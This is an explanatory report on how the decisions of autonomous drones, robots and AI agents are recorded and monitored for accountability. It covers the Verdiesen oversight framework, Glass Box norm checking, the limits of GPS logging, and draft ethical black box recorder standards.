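# Recording and monitoring the decisions of autonomous systems during operation

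## What checks before and after a mission leave out

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own steps towards a goal people have set. Examples include military drones, driverless cars, some robots, and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software and reading the results. Recording a system's decisions means storing what it sensed, decided and did. Monitoring them means checking during the task whether the system is following the rules that apply to it. People do both so that, when a system breaks a rule or harms someone, they can find out what happened and who is accountable.

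In a hypothetical military mission, operators give an unarmed surveillance drone a map, the boundaries of the area it must stay inside, and the coordinates of two places to avoid. One is a restricted zone, and the other is an area where an opponent can disrupt its electronics. The drone works out its own route. Its radio link drops soon after take-off, and nobody hears from it until it lands. The operators then compare its flight path with the map and find that it crossed the restricted zone.

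The operators know who approved this flight, what the weather forecast was, which coordinates they loaded, and where the drone entered and left the zone. They don't know why it entered. A strong wind may have pushed it off course, which would point to whoever cleared the flight in that weather. It may have detected jamming and flown around it, through the zone, because its software ranked one rule above the other, which would point to whoever set that priority. Or a fault may have made the route planner misread the boundary, which would point to the manufacturer. The path on the map could look the same in all three cases.

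Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, drew up this mission and based its three rules on operating rules already in use at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They call a rule that imposes or forbids a course of action a norm. Norms bind the operators as well as the drone, so skipping a required approval and crossing the zone are both norm violations, whether or not they cause harm. "In flight" means the time between the start and end of a mission or task, even for systems that never leave the ground.

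### What it takes to hold someone to account

Verdiesen and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity or pressure to resign, but some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

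This narrow definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. Publishing every flight log online would be transparency, which helps a forum but doesn't create one. Giving the drone strict orders would be control. Bovens treats accountability as one of many forms of control, a retrospective one in which the actor explains itself afterward, even if the prospect of having to do so changes how it behaves beforehand.

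What a record must contain depends on the forum that will use it. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political forums (such as parliaments), courts, administrative bodies (such as auditors and inspectors), professional peers, and interest groups or the wider public. They want different information and judge by different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. In the drone's case, a commander may only need to know where it went, while a court may need to know who could have foreseen this.

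Bovens defines the actor as a person or an organisation, but applications to machines blur this. Verdiesen's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), extends the drone study. When she maps the surveillance mission onto her framework, she puts the drone itself in the actor's place. A drone can't be obliged to justify itself, and no consequence would mean anything to it. Under Bovens's definition, a person or an organisation has to explain the drone's conduct, and the drone's record is evidence for that explanation.

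It is often unclear which person or organisation should answer for an outcome, because many people contribute to it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and sets out four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, any one member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers the last the fairest way to assign blame. It is also the most demanding, because the forum must know who did what. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can properly be held responsible for what an autonomous system does, a worry they call the responsibility gap.

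### A grid with two empty cells

To find out where oversight of autonomous weapons fails, Verdiesen and colleagues use a grid that they call the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. Its columns are the phases before, during and after deployment. Its rows are three layers. The technical layer is the machine, the socio-technical layer is the people who operate it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. That makes nine numbered blocks, each of which should hold some means of control. Verdiesen fills them with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for conventional weapons:

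| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | 2. Targeting process | 3. Evaluation report to parliament |
| Socio-technical | 4. Rules of engagement | 5. Forward air controller | 6. After-action report |
| Technical | 7. Weapon control status | 8. Guidance loop, in weapons that have one | 9. Battle damage assessment |

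Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may use force. A forward air controller is the soldier who directs an attack from the air and can control the weapon's release more or less tightly. The weapon control status sets in advance how closely people must control a weapon.

Autonomy leaves block 5 empty because a person still sets the goal but the system chooses how to reach it. Verdiesen calls this executive autonomy. Once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way, nobody can direct its particular actions. Partly autonomous weapons may respond to an operator, but Verdiesen leaves open how well an operator could keep up with something that fast and complicated.

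Block 2 is less clear-cut. Verdiesen's review of the academic literature found no process by which an institution oversees a system while it is in use. The Dutch forces do have a process in this block, a six-phase targeting cycle that runs from the commander's aims to an assessment of the results. But the military runs it without independent oversight, and soldiers who break the law answer to a military court afterwards. She counts the block as empty for autonomous weapons because no independent mechanism monitors what the weapon does.

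The two gaps also weaken blocks outside their own column. After the mission, operators give their account (block 6) and a forum reviews it (block 3). Verdiesen argues that if no independent institution monitored the deployment, none can confirm that the conduct described in the account took place. The forum then has to judge the operators on their own evidence.

The argument seems right, but it covers two separate needs. One is for somebody with authority to watch the system and perhaps stop it. The other is for evidence that the actor did not produce and cannot rewrite, which the later review depends on. A live observer could meet both needs, but a recorder that the operators cannot access could meet the second without an observer.

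Verdiesen links the empty blocks to two kinds of accountability gap. Block 2 leaves a governance gap, where no institution presses people to explain themselves. Block 5 leaves a socio-technical gap, which she defines as covering operators who lack the skill to interpret what the machine did, even though an expert could. She also describes a technical gap, where nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decisions, so a willing and capable operator still has nothing to report. The operators of the stray drone are nearly in that position.

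### Why the drone study checked only before and after the flight

To fill these gaps, the 2021 study used the Glass Box method, which translates values into conditions that people can check on a system's inputs and outputs. The grid puts this checking in the "during" column, but in the worked example it happens before and after the flight, and the drone is a black box in between. Before take-off, planners confirm that they have a map, suitable weather and the boundaries of all three areas, and then seek approval. After landing, someone compares the flight path by hand with the three norms and the planned route, and records any violation in the debrief report.

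Verdiesen and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. First, they assume that the drone and its operators have no contact in flight, whether because communications fail, an opponent interferes with them, or the operators are unprepared. This assumption is plausible because, as they point out, designers of emergency-response drones already treat autonomous flight as a necessity for similar reasons. Second, manufacturers often keep their software closed, so a method that needed access to it would not work on many drones. Third, the people who must answer for a flight often lack the technical training to follow checks on a drone's internal logic.

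Checking a drone only before and after a mission has the advantage that the same procedure works on any drone, whatever software it runs. But none of the three reasons for this choice rules out keeping a record in flight. A missing link only prevents people on the ground from watching. Closed software makes it hard to record the drone's reasoning, though a separate device could still log its position and what its camera saw. People without training may be unable to read a detailed record, but an investigator with the right skills could read it for them.

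The study's check after landing requires a flight path. Without a link, that path has to come from something on board, or from a radar or another aircraft that happened to be tracking the flight. A later, invented example in the 2024 thesis requires much more than a path. An armed drone may engage a group only if its facial recognition identifies them as opponents with 99% confidence. It attacks three people. The review afterwards finds that the software assigned two of them a confidence of 100% and the third 97%, and that it applied the threshold to the group's average. Nobody could have learned this by observing the strike. The review needed the individual scores, so the weapon must have stored them or sent them before it fired.

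The 2021 study describes its model as a toy example and lists the lack of in-flight monitoring among its limitations. It proposes future work on how autonomous systems behave during operation, including what a drone decides in flight. Because violations during operation affect safety, the study argues, the decisions of drones and other autonomous systems should be monitored and documented so that people can account for the violations. In the thesis, three years later, Verdiesen repeats the call and asks for a scenario with in-flight communication, to work out how a system's decisions should be monitored and documented so that people can account for its behaviour when it violates a norm.

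### What people in the Dutch army expect

In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) later applied the framework to the organisation it was drawn from. He read three policy documents and interviewed eleven people in and around the Royal Netherlands Army who work on the operational, legal or technical side of autonomous weapons. Like Verdiesen, he found blocks 2 and 5 empty.

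That agreement is weaker evidence than it could be, because the army's autonomous weapons were not yet fully operational and the interviewees were mostly describing plans and expectations. The absence of ongoing control also follows almost directly from calling a weapon autonomous. Finally, Schipper had no access to classified material, which would contain many details of real oversight.

His more useful finding concerns block 7, the requirements that people give the machine beforehand. Interviewees liked the idea of a rule such as "engage only above a certain confidence" but could not say what a given score meant in practice. There is no accepted way to compare a score of 0.95 with how well a human soldier identifies targets, and a model trained in one environment may do worse in another. If nobody knows what the threshold guarantees, a commander can't know what he or she has authorised,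 and a record that the weapon met the threshold is weak evidence that it identified the target correctly.

Schipper concludes that the framework is good for identifying where oversight is missing but poor for deciding what oversight to add. He argues that output checks suit navigation norms, such as keeping out of a zone, because anyone can compare a path with a boundary, but that they don't suit targeting rules. Whether a weapon attacked only combatants depends on how reliably it tells combatants from civilians, and its outputs can't establish that unless earlier testing has shown that they are trustworthy.

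The interviewees were fairly optimistic about records. One said that people remember selectively, especially when they may face punishment, whereas an autonomous system needs a camera anyway and can log everything. If the system comes back, investigators can retrieve the logs and replay the mission in a simulation. But some weapons are built not to come back. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself and its logs in the attack. Several interviewees suggested sending a second drone to watch, and one wondered whether anybody should want a weapon whose conduct nobody can observe.

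### What a lost link rules out

The 2021 study infers that, because there is no radio link, people can neither oversee norm violations during the flight nor intervene. This is true for people on the ground. But recording, checking, oversight and intervention are separate functions, and those that don't use the radio can still be carried out in flight.

**Recording on board** needs a sensor, storage and power. A drone out of contact can log its position, what it detected and which route it chose, and its operators can read the log after recovering the drone. It would have helped most with the stray drone, since a jamming warning logged just before the turn would favour one explanation over the other two.

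**Automatic checking on board** means that a program on the drone compares the drone's conduct with its norms during flight. Verdiesen and colleagues mention an automated flag for a drone that leaves its planned path, a check that needs neither a person nor a radio. The norms must, however, be on board in a form that the program can apply. Coordinates are easy to load, but a norm about the privacy of people in a nearby village is much harder. The program also cannot check for a restricted zone that someone declares after the link is lost.

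**Live human oversight** requires someone to see what the system is doing while it operates, so the drone has to send that person information. A one-way link is enough for this.

**Intervention** means changing what the system does. People on the ground need a link that carries commands to the drone. A program on board can also intervene, such as by turning the drone back when it nears the boundary, if people decided beforehand when it should. Even with a working link, people may be unable to intervene. Schipper found that human authority to intervene can exist in name only when time is short or communications are poor.

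The 2024 thesis asks how to monitor and document a system's decisions in a scenario with in-flight communication, but the question is also worth asking without communication. Losing the link prevents live oversight and remote intervention, but recording, checking and on-board intervention remain possible. Whatever broke the link may also impair these functions. For example, jamming that blocks radio communication can also disrupt satellite positioning, and a drone with a wrong position estimate will check that position against the map and then store it.

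## Turning rules into conditions that can be checked

No test can directly establish that a drone "respected privacy" or "flew lawfully". Someone first has to decide what those words require on a particular flight, then reduce that to something a person or program can check, such as a position or a signature on an approval form. The Glass Box method, which the Dutch drone study adapted, is a procedure for doing this. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues designed it for AI systems in general in *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019). People turn values into testable requirements in the interpretation stage, then test whether the system meets them in the observation stage.

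### From a value to a requirement

The paper's example is a bank that uses an AI system to decide on mortgages and wants the decisions to be fair. This could mean fairness between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, or over time, so that the bank doesn't change its policy overnight. Each reading leads to different norms. For the first, the paper suggests that the bank should grant any loan whose monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. For the second, it suggests that customers in the same five-year age bracket, with incomes within $100 a month of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000.

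A "counts as" relation links each norm to the value above it, in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, in this bank's mortgage decisions, granting every loan below the 30% line counts as treating customers fairly. The statement includes the context because the same conduct can satisfy a value in one setting but not in another.

The last step turns a norm into a requirement on the system's inputs or outputs. Suppose that, for the customer, telling the bank only what the tax agency already knows counts as respecting privacy. The system must then receive no other kind of personal data. The paper calls this link "for the sake of", because the bank restricts the data for the sake of the privacy norm.

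The result is a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. Because people have to write down every link, critics can find exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts that similar customers deserve similar decisions may still object to using age to define "similar", and the paper warns that bias can enter through such criteria.

### From a test result back to the value

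In the observation stage, each test marks one requirement as true or false, and the results then pass back up the hierarchy. A value that depends on several norms together is not satisfied if any of them fails, while a value that needs only one of several norms is satisfied if any of them is met.

Aler Tubella and colleagues say a machine must be able to verify a requirement with the time and resources available, and the check must be quick and use few enough resources to run at any moment. The 30% rule passes easily because it concerns one applicant at a time. "Treat similar applicants alike" is much harder to check because checking it means comparing every decision with many others.

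The limits must also be neither too tight nor too loose for the system. A rule that no mortgage rate may exceed 1.5 times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times, but if the central bank's rate falls to zero, the lender can't charge any interest. A limit of the central bank's rate plus two percentage points would still allow interest in that case, though the paper suggests it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

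According to the paper's abstract, a system that stays inside the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value. Later, the paper describes the tests more cautiously as an approximation of compliance. The cautious description seems right, because the guarantee holds only for someone who accepts every "counts as" statement linking the tests to the value. For example, a bank that passes its own tests has met only its own definition of fairness.

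### The three norms of the surveillance flight

Verdiesen and colleagues applied the method to the surveillance flight, placing all the tests before take-off or after landing. The drone must not cross the Restricted Operating Zone, must avoid the electronic warfare threat (the area where an opponent can disrupt its electronics), and must remain in its area of operation.

In her thesis, Verdiesen turns the norms into requirements on the flight path, for example that the drone can plot its waypoints by GPS. She then turns these requirements into monitoring inputs, which are the GPS coordinates of the three areas.

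The study took its norms from existing military rules, so it skipped the top of the hierarchy. It does name lawfulness as a fundamental value for any drone flight, and a simplified version of the missing links could look like this:

- lawful path = outside the restricted zone AND outside the threat area AND inside the area of operation
- lawful mission = lawful path AND valid approval

The condition "outside the restricted zone" is false for the stray drone. Its path is therefore unlawful under this definition, and so is the mission, even though the approval was in order. A reviewer can trace the failure to that one requirement.

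Because the study started from ready-made rules, it also did not test the method's hardest step, which is deriving norms from values. For the thesis, Verdiesen separately asked people to discuss the values at stake in autonomous weapons, and trust in the weapon's decision-making emerged as crucial. She left deriving norms from those values to later work. That would be a harder test than the three zones, because trust can't be defined by coordinates as a zone can.

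### How the model produces a debrief report

Verdiesen and colleagues modelled the procedure as a Coloured Petri Net to show that people could carry it out. A Coloured Petri Net is a diagram that represents a process as states and the events that connect them. Tokens mark the states that currently hold. An event can occur only when every state leading into it has a token. When it occurs, it removes those tokens and places new ones in the states that follow. The tokens are called "coloured" because they can carry data.

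In the planning half of the model, each successful check before take-off adds a token and lets the process continue. If the planners lack the boundaries of the area of operation, the process enters a loop to request them. If the weather is bad, the planners replan the mission. When everything is in place, they calculate the flight path, seek approval and request a drone. If the approver refuses, the planners must resolve the reason before the process can continue. The drone then flies the mission and returns to the pool.

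The evaluation half runs the zone check and the route check side by side. The route check tests whether the drone departed from its plan. If the stray drone avoided the threat area and never left its area of operation, those two criteria pass to the next stage, while the failed zone check leads to an entry in the debrief report. The last step is drafting the report, which a forum can then use in its review.

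The model treats the whole flight as one step between planning and evaluation, so it cannot represent decisions the drone makes during the flight. The report can list a crossing and a deviation, but not the reason for either. In her thesis, Verdiesen again calls the model a toy example. She suggests evaluating it by using software to explore every state it can reach, or by asking experts in military drones whether its steps match real planning and debriefing. She reports no results from either method. For now, the model shows that the procedure can be written down and simulated. Whether the procedure would catch a real violation depends on the flight path the reviewer receives.

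### How a log can miss a crossing

Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres per second and logs its position every 10 seconds. It takes 8 seconds to fly straight across a zone 200 metres wide. If the timing of the log is unrelated to the crossing, there is an 80% chance that the drone logs a position inside the zone. In the other 20% of cases, a reviewer who looks only at the logged positions will conclude that the drone obeyed the norm.

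More generally, if the crossing has length *L*, the drone's speed is *v* and the interval between fixes is *T*, the chance of a miss is 1 − *L*/(*vT*) when *L* is shorter than *vT*. With one fix per second, the fixes are 25 metres apart, so about eight of them fall inside the zone on the same crossing. But a drone that crosses only 20 metres of the zone at a corner is inside for 0.8 seconds, and the log again misses it one time in five.

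One position per second is an ordinary rate. The US rule on remote identification (reproduced on CustomsMobile) requires drones to broadcast at least one message per second. Another US regulation (published in the eCFR) sets the same minimum for position reports from airborne aircraft that carry a tracking transmitter. A military drone that must not transmit could store its positions instead.

A reviewer can also use the existing fixes to check the path between them. *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026), a paper on authenticating drones' identification messages, joins consecutive positions with a straight line and tests whether the line enters a no-fly zone. This test would detect the straight 200-metre crossing even when both fixes lie outside the zone, but it would miss a drone that turned into the zone after one fix and left before the next.

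Liu, Hojjati and colleagues (2018), in *AliDrone*, use a stricter test that asks where the drone could have been. Between two fixes, a drone can't have covered more distance than its top speed allows. All the points it could have reached form an ellipse, with the two fixes as its focal points:

distance to first fix + distance to second fix ≤ top speed × time between fixes

If the ellipse doesn't touch the zone, the drone must have stayed out between the two fixes; otherwise, it may have entered. If the drone in the example has a top speed of 45 metres per second, roughly the US limit that Liu and colleagues use, it could have strayed about 187 metres to either side of the straight line between fixes 10 seconds and 250 metres apart. With one fix per second, that distance shrinks to about 19 metres.

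A logger can prove that a vehicle stayed out of a zone without always recording at its highest rate. Liu and colleagues built one that takes more GPS fixes as it approaches a zone, and tested it in a car. As the car drove away from the edge of a five-mile zone around an airport, the logger needed 14 fixes to prove that the car had stayed out, whereas a logger set to once per second took 649. They then drove about a mile through a residential area, treating 94 houses as small no-fly zones. Fixed rates of two and three fixes per second left 39 and 9 intervals in which the car might have entered a zone. The adaptive logger did as well as a fixed rate of five per second, but it still left a gap about 25 feet from one zone when the GPS receiver missed an update.

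In the AliDrone scheme, the operator must prove that the drone could not have entered a no-fly zone, so an unexplained gap in the log counts as a violation. This rule gives operators a reason to keep good logs, but it can also penalise them for a faulty receiver.

All of this assumes that the GPS fixes are right. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a paper on monitoring autonomous aircraft, describes how reflected signals or too few satellites make GPS positions imprecise, and how the errors can add up to a large deviation from the expected path. It suggests comparing the speed that the GPS module reports with the speed calculated from an accelerometer. The AliDrone design does not cover GPS spoofing, in which someone broadcasts false satellite signals. A reviewer therefore also needs other sensor data from the flight to judge whether to believe a flight path.

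### Sorting norms by the evidence they need

Even a perfect flight path settles only some norms. What a reviewer needs depends on what the norm is about:

| Evidence needed | Example norms | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Position alone | Keep out of a zone; stay below a certain height | A reliable path and the boundaries in force |
| The system's beliefs | Do not follow anyone identified as a civilian; leave an area after detecting jamming | A record of what the software concluded, and when |
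| Human judgement | Keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage; respect privacy near a village | Enough of the circumstances for a person to judge |

Rules about position are the easiest to turn into checkable conditions, though the results can still be uncertain. The US remote identification rule requires a drone's reported altitude to be within 150 feet of its true altitude with 95% probability, so a drone that reports 350 feet could be breaking a 400-foot limit.

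The second group depends on beliefs, meaning what the software has concluded about its surroundings, such as the label it gives to an object in a camera image. For example, two surveillance drones with different software are under orders not to follow anyone they identify as a civilian. Each films a farmer carrying a spade and follows him for two minutes. The first drone's software labels him a civilian, but its route planner ignores the label. The second drone's software mistakes the spade for a rifle and labels him a fighter. Although both drones received the same images and flew the same path, only the first broke the norm. The second followed the norm on the basis of a false belief, and its fault lies in image recognition.

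A method that looks only at inputs and outputs has to give both drones the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018), a survey of how programs and people check compliance, calls a monitor partial if it can't distinguish two courses of behaviour. It separates norms about outward conduct, which an outside observer can check, from norms about a system's internal deliberation, which can be checked only with some access to its internal state. It associates the outward kind with law and society and the inward kind with personal principles. The farmer example doesn't fit that pairing, because a military order can also depend on what the system believed.

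The survey describes two remedies for a partial monitor. The first is to extract more information from the system. If the drone stores the label it assigned to the farmer, the label becomes another output, and a reviewer can compare it with what the drone did next. Designers therefore have some choice over where to draw the boundary of the glass box. However, the reviewer has to trust that the planner used the stored label.

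The second remedy is to weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every breach. An order not to follow civilians might become an order not to fly over the villages marked on the map. Anyone with the flight path can check compliance with the new order, but it doesn't protect a farmer outside those villages.

Norms in the third group are hard to handle with either remedy. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no sensor measures whether harm is excessive. Privacy is a milder case. Verdiesen and colleagues leave information gathering near a village to future work, along with what they call fuzzier norms. Planners could decide that switching off the camera within 500 metres of the village counts as respecting privacy. But a long lens can see into a courtyard from 600 metres, while a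 camera pointing at an empty road from 400 metres invades nobody's privacy. A program can apply the 500-metre rule, but a person still has to judge whether it protected the villagers.

The same norm can also belong to different groups depending on how people write it. "Avoid the electronic warfare threat" is a norm about position if planners supply coordinates. If they expect the drone to detect the jamming and turn away, it is a norm about beliefs, and the flight path alone isn't enough to tell whether the drone complied.

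### How much of the system to leave closed

Verdiesen and colleagues treated the drone as a black box so that their method would work with proprietary software and any technology, and so that lay people could use it. Aler Tubella and colleagues had earlier given related reasons, noting that some algorithms are hard to explain and that revealing how they work can expose trade secrets or personal data. They also point out that the decisions of people and companies can be just as opaque, and that society handles this through audits, contracts and monitoring. Buyers can also use external tests to compare products that work in completely different ways, or to check one product against two interpretations of the same value.

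These are good reasons to test from outside wherever that is enough, but weaker reasons for never looking inside. Secrecy is partly a matter of contract, and a defence ministry that buys drones can make access to some internal data a condition of purchase, without requiring the manufacturer to hand over its source code. It would help a great deal if the stray drone had stored whether it detected jamming, which route it chose, and where its planner placed the zone's boundary. Together, these records could help an investigator tell whether the drone strayed because of wind, a deliberate detour or a planning fault. Drones with very different software could store all three in a common format, so the method need not depend on one technology.

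### What a later challenge requires

A reviewer also needs to know the circumstances in which the system made its decision. To handle challenges to automated decisions, *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every decision-making system should come with a compliance contract, a formal specification of the rules it must follow. A challenge then becomes a request to verify that the system kept to the contract in that case.

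One example is Lufthansa's automated pricing, which raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. When the German competition authority investigated, Lufthansa at first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously, but the authority said this had no bearing on its decision. It cleared the airline because the cheaper booking classes had sold out and the price range within each class was comparable with earlier years.

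The paper turns these findings into two norms. The airline must fill cheaper classes before it opens more expensive ones, and the price range of a class must stay within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. The fare a passenger paid is an output, but it isn't enough to show whether the airline followed either norm. An investigator also needs to know when each class went on sale and sold out, and needs five years of past prices. The paper calls such facts the "state of the world" at the time of the decision, and argues that organisations must record them along with the system's inputs.

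For the drone, the state of the world includes the boundaries of the restricted zone at the time of the flight. If commanders redraw the zone the next morning, a reviewer using the new map may report a false violation or miss a real one.

The software version matters for a similar reason. *Contestable Black Boxes* argues that if a system learns from new data, reviewers must evaluate the version that made the contested decision. Suppose the manufacturer updates the drone's route planner a week after the flight. If investigators feed the old sensor data into the new planner and it steers round the zone, they have learned very little about why the old version crossed it.

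The paper doesn't recommend checking every decision as the system makes it, because checking can slow the system down and may need outside information that the system doesn't have. An organisation might check only critical decisions, or wait until someone challenges a decision and accept the penalties if it has broken a rule. Waiting reduces the amount of checking, but the organisation must already have the records when a challenge comes, and it can't know in advance which decision someone will contest.

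According to the paper, the approach should work best for clear rules about the system's own behaviour that depend little on the outside world. The paper also notes that exhaustive records can be technically difficult to keep and can conflict with data protection. Where they are missing, it suggests rerunning the decision under a monitor, which may still reveal some violations. For a drone, that would require at least the flight's sensor data and a copy of the software used on that flight.

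## What a recorder stores and for how long

The designers of a recorder choose what it stores, how often, and when new data replaces old. An investigator can't later add what the designers left out.

### From aircraft to robots

Flight data recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958. At first they stored the time, navigation data and the pilots' movements of the controls, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters, including the headings, speeds and altitudes selected on the autopilot.

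Cars have a simpler device, the event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed, throttle and braking from the last seconds before a crash. About 99.5% of 2021-model light vehicles in the United States had one that met federal requirements, according to *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

Both devices were made for vehicles with a person at the controls. They record how the vehicle moved and what the person did, but not why. Aircraft partly make up for this by also carrying a cockpit voice recorder, in use since 1966, which captures pilots telling each other what they intend to do, as well as sounds such as stall warnings. An autonomous system has no such conversation, so any record of its reasons has to come from its software.

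Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). It would continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data", which covers what happens between sensing and moving. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that if the recorder kept the successive states of a robot's ethical governor, the part that handles its ethical reasoning, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a governor built from explicit rules, but much less so for a neural network. The paper left open what to store, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

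*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more specific list for Pepper, a social robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The recorder would store sampled camera images and sound, motor commands, joint positions, and the robot's speech, location, battery level, Wi-Fi status and high-level decisions. Ideally, it would keep both the raw audio of spoken commands and the speech recogniser's text. If a user said "don't go" and the recogniser wrote "go", the two records together would show that the robot obeyed a command it had misheard.

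### The 2022 draft standard

The 2022 paper by Winfield and colleagues includes a draft open standard for such a recorder, which they published as version 0.1 and opened to comments. The draft specifies a software module and does not cover hardware. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had by then tested several versions of the recorder, including one for the e-puck robot and one for MIRO.

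Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, which must not affect what the robot does. If the recorder could send commands or corrections, investigators would have to consider whether it had contributed to an accident. The draft acknowledges in a footnote that this rule also prevents a robot from consulting its own recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?"

The recorder holds three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder, and a responsible person with contact details. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. The remaining records, called "robot data", describe the robot's operation. The draft suggests a default of storing motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds. It also suggests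 storing events, such as a user's command, whenever they occur. Those rates suit a slow indoor robot, but a drone flying at 25 metres per second would travel 50 metres between sensor records and 250 metres between images.

Every record carries the date and time on the recorder's clock. Robot data records also carry the time on the robot's own clock, because the two may differ. Suppose the stray drone's software reports jamming at 10:15:20 on the drone's clock, and the recorder logs the start of the turn at 10:15:22 on the recorder's clock. The drone seems to have detected jamming and then turned. But if the drone's clock was four seconds slow, the report came at 10:15:24 on the recorder's clock, two seconds after the turn began, and can't have caused it. With both times in each robot data record, an investigator can calculate the difference between the clocks and correct for it.

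The draft's sample log has a similar problem. A user's "Run" command is stamped 08:40:27 but comes after a record stamped 08:40:38. This is presumably a typing error in the example, but in a real log, an investigator would have to work out whether a clock had jumped or a record was in the wrong place.

Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If an investigator recalculates the code and gets a different result, the record has changed since the recorder wrote it. This works well for detecting accidental damage, such as from a failing memory chip. It offers little protection against tampering, because the draft uses a non-cryptographic checksum, which someone who edits a record can recalculate. Hash chains, which tie each record to the one before, make such edits easier to detect.

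The store has room for a fixed number of robot data records. When it is full, each new record overwrites the oldest one, so the recorder always holds the most recent stretch of operation and nothing older.

### What a missing reason costs

The draft has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), a blog post about his first attempt at the code, Winfield gives an example with three parts: the code 2 for "turn left", the number 40 for the angle in degrees, and the text "avoid obstacle right".

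In the draft's sample record, a small wheeled robot turns left and records the reason "obstacle detected". Six of its eight infrared sensors read 0.05, and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. An investigator can see what the robot decided and why, and can check the reason against the sensor readings. If all eight had read 0.05, the investigator would need to find out why the software reported an obstacle.

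The decision field in a robot data record is optional, and a robot that fills it in may still leave the reason blank. Every other field is optional too, including those for motors and cameras, except the record's size, times and checksum. Some fields have to be optional, since a robot without wheels can't report wheel angles. But a recorder could meet the standard while storing almost nothing that explains an accident. Even the robot's version number is optional, although an investigator who wants to rerun a decision needs to know which software made it.

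Without a stored reason for the stray drone's path, investigators would have to rely on what else the recorder kept. The draft has separate fields for the position a motor was told to take and the position it took. If the drone stored its commanded and actual headings in the same way, they could help to identify wind as the cause, because the drone would have drifted sideways while its software kept commanding the planned course. The headings could not distinguish a detour around jamming from a misread boundary, because the software would have commanded the turn in both cases. Investigators would then have to look for signs of jamming in other data, or try to rerun the planner.

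An investigator needs the list of decision codes to interpret even a complete decision field, because the draft allows up to 9,999 codes, such as "0020", and lets the manufacturer or operator define them. A blank reason is also ambiguous, since the software may have had no reason to give or the manufacturer may have chosen not to store one. A manufacturer worried about being sued might well prefer to leave an optional field empty. A later version of the standard could require the field and add a code for "no reason available", which would at least force the manufacturer to state which it was.

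### How much fits in the store

The time before a recorder starts overwriting depends on its capacity and on how fast data comes in:

recording time = capacity ÷ (size of each record × records per second)

Suppose a drone writes ten records a second, each of 2 kilobytes (kB). That is 20 kB a second, which fills 1 gigabyte (GB), or a million kB, in 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. If the designers add one 100 kB camera image a second, five times as much data as all the other records combined, the total rises to 120 kB a second and the same gigabyte fills in about 2.3 hours.

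The file format also affects how long the store lasts. The draft standard stores images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte and so doubles their size. In the example above, each image would grow to 200 kB, and the store would last only about an hour and a quarter. Plain text is easier to inspect with simple tools, but for images this convenience takes up a lot of storage.

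More storage solves much of the problem. At 120 kB a second, 25 hours of recording takes 10.8 GB, which fits easily on an ordinary memory card. High-quality video needs far more space. Eight cameras, each producing 30 uncompressed high-definition colour images a second, generate about 1.5 GB a second, so a driverless car that stored all of this would fill 10.8 GB in about seven seconds. Designers therefore have to compress the images, store fewer of them, or keep only the parts that the software used.

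### Recording continuously or after a trigger

A recorder that continuously overwrites its oldest data loses the record of an incident if nobody stops it in time. In July 2017 an Air Canada airliner, cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco, lined up with a parallel taxiway instead. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the ground as it aborted the landing. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft stayed in service, so its voice recorder, which held two hours of sound, overwrote the pilots' conversation before the airline learned how serious the event had been. Investigators therefore had no direct evidence of how the pilots had understood the situation.

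The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recording had been overwritten, and at least 14 more investigations since then with the same problem. The rule raises the minimum recording length from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft. The FAA estimates the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 per recorder, and in some cases close to nothing. Cheap memory has removed most of the reason to keep only a short period of audio.

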